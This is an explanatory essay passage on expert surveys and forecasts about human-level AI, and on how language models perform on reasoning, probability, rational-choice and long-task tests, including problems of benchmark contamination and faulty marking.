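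The question behind the 76% asked only about making current approaches bigger, and it covered all of them, although people often quote the figure as a verdict on language models. Someone who thought that a modest change to today's networks would be enough could also have answered "unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were from universities, 19% were from companies and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the people who answered the AGI question may have been those with a particular interest in AGI. The answers date from early 2025 at the latest, before much of the recent progress in reasoning.

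A newer poll gives a less lopsided result. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough and 26.2% thought they might be. For a machine far beyond the best human experts, 69.6% expected a breakthrough to be necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

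The poll was small, and its question differed from AAAI's, so the two results don't show that researchers have changed their minds. Only 3.9% of respondents thought AGI impossible, which is the most relevant result for the project as a whole, while 22.3% thought it already existed. Most of those who doubt present methods expect other methods to succeed.

### Surveys about dates

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

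Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. The table gives the year by which the chance reaches 50% in the combined answers. The earlier figures for occupations come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

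| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the fact that automating labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A change of wording can evidently move the answer by half a century, so it is unwise to rely on either date.

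Researchers surveyed in 2016 put the first date at 2061, 45 years ahead. By 2024 the forecast wait had shrunk to 18 years, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many earlier predictions. Habit alone would have kept the wait at about twenty years throughout, so researchers were probably responding to real progress, though not necessarily by the right amount.

Nine in ten of those invited did not answer in 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for nonresponse bias in the 2023 survey, but no check can reveal the opinions of people who didn't reply. Researchers at the leading companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers know more about the newest systems, but they also have money at stake.

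Survey results are also easy to misread when an estimate is conditional. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will exist before 2100 and says that, if it does, it is as likely to arrive by 2050 as later. The expert's overall chance for 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%, and the even-odds date is later than 2050.

Another mistake is to confuse a forecast of what will happen with a forecast of what people will say. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, launched a panel of AI experts in June 2025. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, readers objected that the Institute had confused the two in a report. It had presented a 23% result as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, when experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Someone could be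 sure that 23% will choose it and still think the scenario very unlikely. The Institute corrected the wording.

### Have experts been too cautious?

When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, the Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave an average of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave an average of 2.3%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026, the Institute said the latest test results suggested that its typical expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

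These errors are a reason to expect AI to do better on tests than a typical expert predicts. They are a weaker reason to expect human-level AI early, because a model can win a mathematics medal and still be unable to run an office. Forecasters also disagree about whether progress will speed up. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts on AI gave a 20% chance that six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, would soon take only two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

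Short-term forecasts at least provide the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI compared predictions for 2025 with what happened. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups' predictions for 2025 were so similar that the results could not show which group was right about the following decades.

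## Tests of reasoning and choice in machines

Anyone can test what a particular machine does now, even though forecasters disagree about what machines will do. Psychologists have spent decades collecting problems that people get wrong in predictable ways, and economists have methods for checking whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. Researchers have given language models both kinds of test, along with newer tests that are deliberately unfamiliar or very long.

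### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The cognitive reflection test is a set of short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

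For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski prepared 150 new problems of this kind so that models could not reproduce memorized answers. They gave the problems to 455 people and a series of OpenAI's models, adding GPT-4 in a later version of the paper.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
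| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working before answering. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell to 29%, but it made so many other mistakes that only 28% of its answers were correct. GPT-4 still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer, so it could solve most of the problems without written steps.

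*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of Jev, a model that chooses among listed answers and gives each a probability instead of writing text. Jev answered nine cognitive reflection questions 500 times each and was right every time. The repetition shows that Jev is consistent, but the 4,500 answers are evidence about only nine questions. A system that solved only 72% of such questions would have about a one in twenty chance of getting nine different ones right.

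Models have also improved at working out what people think. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), models that reason at length before answering got almost every question right, far more than models from a few years earlier did. They had slightly more trouble with sarcasm. In one story, a father walks into a messy kitchen and remarks on how clean it is. Two models considered sarcasm but decided that he had only looked at the clean part.

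### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle in which four cards show 7, 8, D and d. Each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an odd number has a capital letter on its other side. Only 7 and d could break the rule, but most people choose 7 and D, and fewer than 10% choose the right pair.

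People do much better when the rule is about what someone ought to do. If the rule is that nurses must wear gloves whenever blood is spilled, people see that they should check the nurse dealing with blood and the nurse without gloves.

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that anyone can download 80 problems about rules of conduct and 80 about abstract rules. Every model did better on the conduct problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all of the conduct problems and 70% of the abstract ones, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5% of the conduct problems and 12.5% of the abstract ones. The stronger models did far better on abstract rules than people usually do, although Abe and colleagues did not test people on the same problems.

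The weaker models' mistakes resemble a human habit called matching bias, choosing the cards that the rule mentions. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have a capital letter. The right cards are now 7 and D, so someone who ignores the "not" and picks the cards mentioned gets the right answer by accident. With rules about conduct, the smaller gpt-oss-20b picked the card that could show that the rule's second half had been broken 55% of the time when the rule contained no "not", and 95% of the time when the second half contained one.

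### Familiar puzzles with new answers

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 people. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

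| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The models and the people were right about equally often overall, but on different questions. On the altered riddles, most of the models' errors came from treating plain questions as trick questions.

To test whether the models had memorized the original riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to continue it. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

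None of the models used extended reasoning, which would have given them a chance to identify Monday as an ordinary answer. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles well. The results show that these models rely heavily on memory when they answer quickly, but not how they would do with extended reasoning.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability problems but 59% on 20 problems chosen to mislead intuition. The best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, got 84% of the misleading problems right. When the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

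One test problem alters the Monty Hall puzzle in a way that changes the answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep are behind the other two. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three. In the new version, one of the sheep is very valuable, so you want it instead of the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart, and the one he reveals is the ordinary sheep.

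If your door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If your door hides the car, he had a choice of two sheep and showed the ordinary one with probability 1/2. If your door hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have shown it. The chance that you already have the valuable sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

In an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, the player should keep the original door, but several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure in 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, where models repeated stock solutions that no longer applied.

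Anyone who holds a certain job and belongs to an activist group also holds that job, so the combination can't be more probable than the job alone, but people often judge that it is. Jev avoided this mistake in all 500 answers to the classic question testing for it, but made it in all 500 answers to an edited version, with over 94% confidence. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more versions. Jev was always right on eleven of them, always wrong on nine, and wrong in 54% of answers overall, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

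Models can also fail on questions that are not versions of famous puzzles. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions, the models tested averaged 40% on questions that depend on an unstated physical fact. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these, with 73%.

### Choosing what to find out

In most tests, the researcher supplies the evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which players collect it themselves. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three light up red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to identify the button that is usually red.

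Before the first press, each button has a 25% chance of being the odd one. If you press a button and see red, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%

A second red from the same button raises this to 52%. The best policy is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be the right one, and it finds the right button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished the experiment played 100 games each and succeeded about 61% of the time. The best model, GPT-5 mini, had about the same success rate.

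Because the researchers knew the best move at every point, they could separate bad presses from bad conclusions. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people or better. But the models chose their presses less well than people did in all 36 combinations of model and setting. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and those from bad presses by only 3.0. A model may form beliefs well from evidence it is given but collect evidence poorly, which is a weakness in an experimenter or a doctor.

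### When choices contradict each other

Questions about what to believe usually have a right answer, but goals differ from person to person. So economists test choices with a revealed-preference test, which asks whether *any* stable set of preferences could explain them.

Suppose apples cost £2 each and pears £1, and a shopper buys three apples and one pear for £7. The next week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys one apple and three pears, again for £7. Each week, the other basket would have cost only £5, so she apparently preferred the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second. If her tastes haven't changed and she would rather have more fruit than less, no consistent set of preferences explains both purchases.

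The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, also covers longer chains of comparisons. If a shopper's purchases show that she likes basket A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she must never buy C when A is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases obeys GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximising some well-behaved measure of satisfaction.

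Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how bad a violation is. For this index, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper prefers her basket to another only if the other would have cost less than a fraction *e* of what she spent. The index is the largest *e* that leaves no contradictions. Our shopper spent £7 each time and could have had the other basket for £5, so her index is 5/7, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

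*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a score of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency. If apples and pears had both cost £1 in the first week, both baskets would have cost £4. The purchases would still break the rule, but lowering *e* even slightly below 1 would remove the contradiction, so the index would be 1.

### How consistent are language models?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to divide sets of 25 budgets between two goods. The goods in each set were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set 100 times and compared the results with those of 347 Americans. They then restated the same prices, replacing "1 point buys so many units" with "1 unit costs so many points".

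| Average efficiency index | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people until the wording changed. Rewording made both less consistent, but it affected people less. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model, version and subject. The theory also assumes a single agent, whereas a language model can play many characters. *Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing one role and testing consistency within it.

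The test can detect incoherent choices, but a high score doesn't show that a machine chooses well. A three-line program that always spends half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues presented language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and asked which they preferred. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single scale of value also predicted most of the larger models' choices. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries far above lives in others.

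Critics questioned whether these answers reveal preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such findings depend heavily on how the questions are designed. When they let the model call two outcomes equal instead of forcing it to choose, it mostly rated lives in different countries as equal. Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and treated picking the first option both times as indifference, but one could equally call it inconsistency. Their evidence that larger models' answers are more consistent with one another is stronger than their evidence about what any model values.

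Psychologists have found that people choose differently when the same options are described differently. When people are given $1,000 and must choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more, most take the $500. When they are given $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, most gamble, although the possible final amounts are the same in both cases.

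Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models released up to 2024 questions like this, along with questions about probability. Larger and newer models answered the probability questions more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. But they answered the preference questions more like people do. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. Greater epistemic rationality thus did not bring greater instrumental rationality in these models. Telling them to act as rational investors helped only modestly.

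Jev, the most recent model tested this way, mostly resists such effects when it has to pick an answer. In a classic problem, rewording gains as losses cuts the share of people who choose the certain option from 72% to 22%. Jev's share fell from 100% to 97%. Jev also never put more money into a bad project because of what had already been spent. But the money already spent raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to about 6 or 7%, which matters if other software acts on those probabilities.

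### Long puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a temporary store and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The method is the same for any number of discs.

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this and three similar puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test models that write out long chains of reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length they solved none. As the puzzles approached that length, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct method hardly helped.

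Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test had measured the wrong thing. The models had to list every move, and at five tokens a move, fifteen discs would take more than 160,000 tokens, over the limit of 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. He also showed that the models had lost marks on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

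Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that each side was partly right. When given only solvable river crossings, models solved very large ones, with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could work in stages.

Carrying out a long list of steps without a mistake is a real skill that these models lacked, but it isn't the same as understanding the method. Someone who understands the method can still fail a long puzzle by making one mistake and not noticing it, as in LeCun's argument about errors. Most people would want to write a program to solve such a puzzle too.

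### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of reasoning on new problems, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small computer games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores better by using fewer actions. People can solve all the games. At release, the best AI system scored 0.50%.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and keeps a record of the game. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input during a long game. Better record-keeping can make a large difference because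 a player who forgets what a button does has to find out again.

The 62.7% figure is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do with software suited to it. Neither figure measures the model alone. The foundation does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, since mastering unfamiliar games is only one part of human thinking.

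The rise from 0.50% in six months also shows that a low score on a new test is a poor guide to what later systems will do. The March result was a fair description of the models available that month, but a critic could have cited it as evidence that AI systems can't learn in new surroundings.

### Tasks measured in hours

METR measures the length of task that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. A simple curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

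P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty rather than how long the model works, since a model may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR published figures of 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the overall growth. METR could determine only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

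A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. In METR's original study, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear goals that a computer can usually check, and they seldom involve other people or extensive background knowledge. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a day and a half.

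### Leaked answers and faulty marking

If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Researchers call this overlap contamination. It is hard to detect because companies rarely publish their training data, and the same question can appear online in many forms. One way to check for it is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Some commercial models could do this, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. Landgrebe and Smith, who use such flaws in tests to question claims about general intelligence, cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method of detection.

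Tests can also score answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model is counted as solving one if its repair passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, including checks that rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

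About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so if none of those could be passed honestly, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. But a model that remembers the official solutions can pass problems it could not otherwise have solved. A score near 80%, which the best systems had reached, could therefore underestimate or overestimate their ability. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models failed them, so it doesn't show how common flaws are in the rest.

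Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with some problems from private code, when it was released, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Some of the gap may come from contamination, but the new problems are also longer and harder, so the share due to contamination is unknown.

### From a score to a general ability

Altered questions are useful because they can show whether a model has learned a method or only remembers answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model has learned the method and gets 95% of both the original and the altered questions right, while another only remembers answers and gets 95% of the originals but 50% of the altered ones right. Both models are equally likely to answer ten original questions correctly, but the first is about 32 times as likely to get exactly nine out of ten altered questions right.

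Real models often fall between these extremes. Jev applied the rule about combined events perfectly in some versions and never in others, so it makes little sense to ask whether it "has" the rule. A person may also be able to check whether nurses are wearing gloves but fail the same problem with letters and numbers, and psychologists don't conclude from this that she can't reason.

Failure is no easier to interpret, since a model may lack an ability, it may have had no time to think, its harness may have lost important information, or the question may have had no answer. Researchers have to change one condition at a time to tell these causes apart, as those replying to Shojaee and colleagues did.

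Comparisons with people need the same care. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts another of Wason's puzzles, in which the player proposes sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. People could choose when to test an idea and when to announce their answer, and they stopped once they were right. The models had to alternate between testing and guessing for a fixed number of turns, so a difference in results could come from the rules as well as the players.
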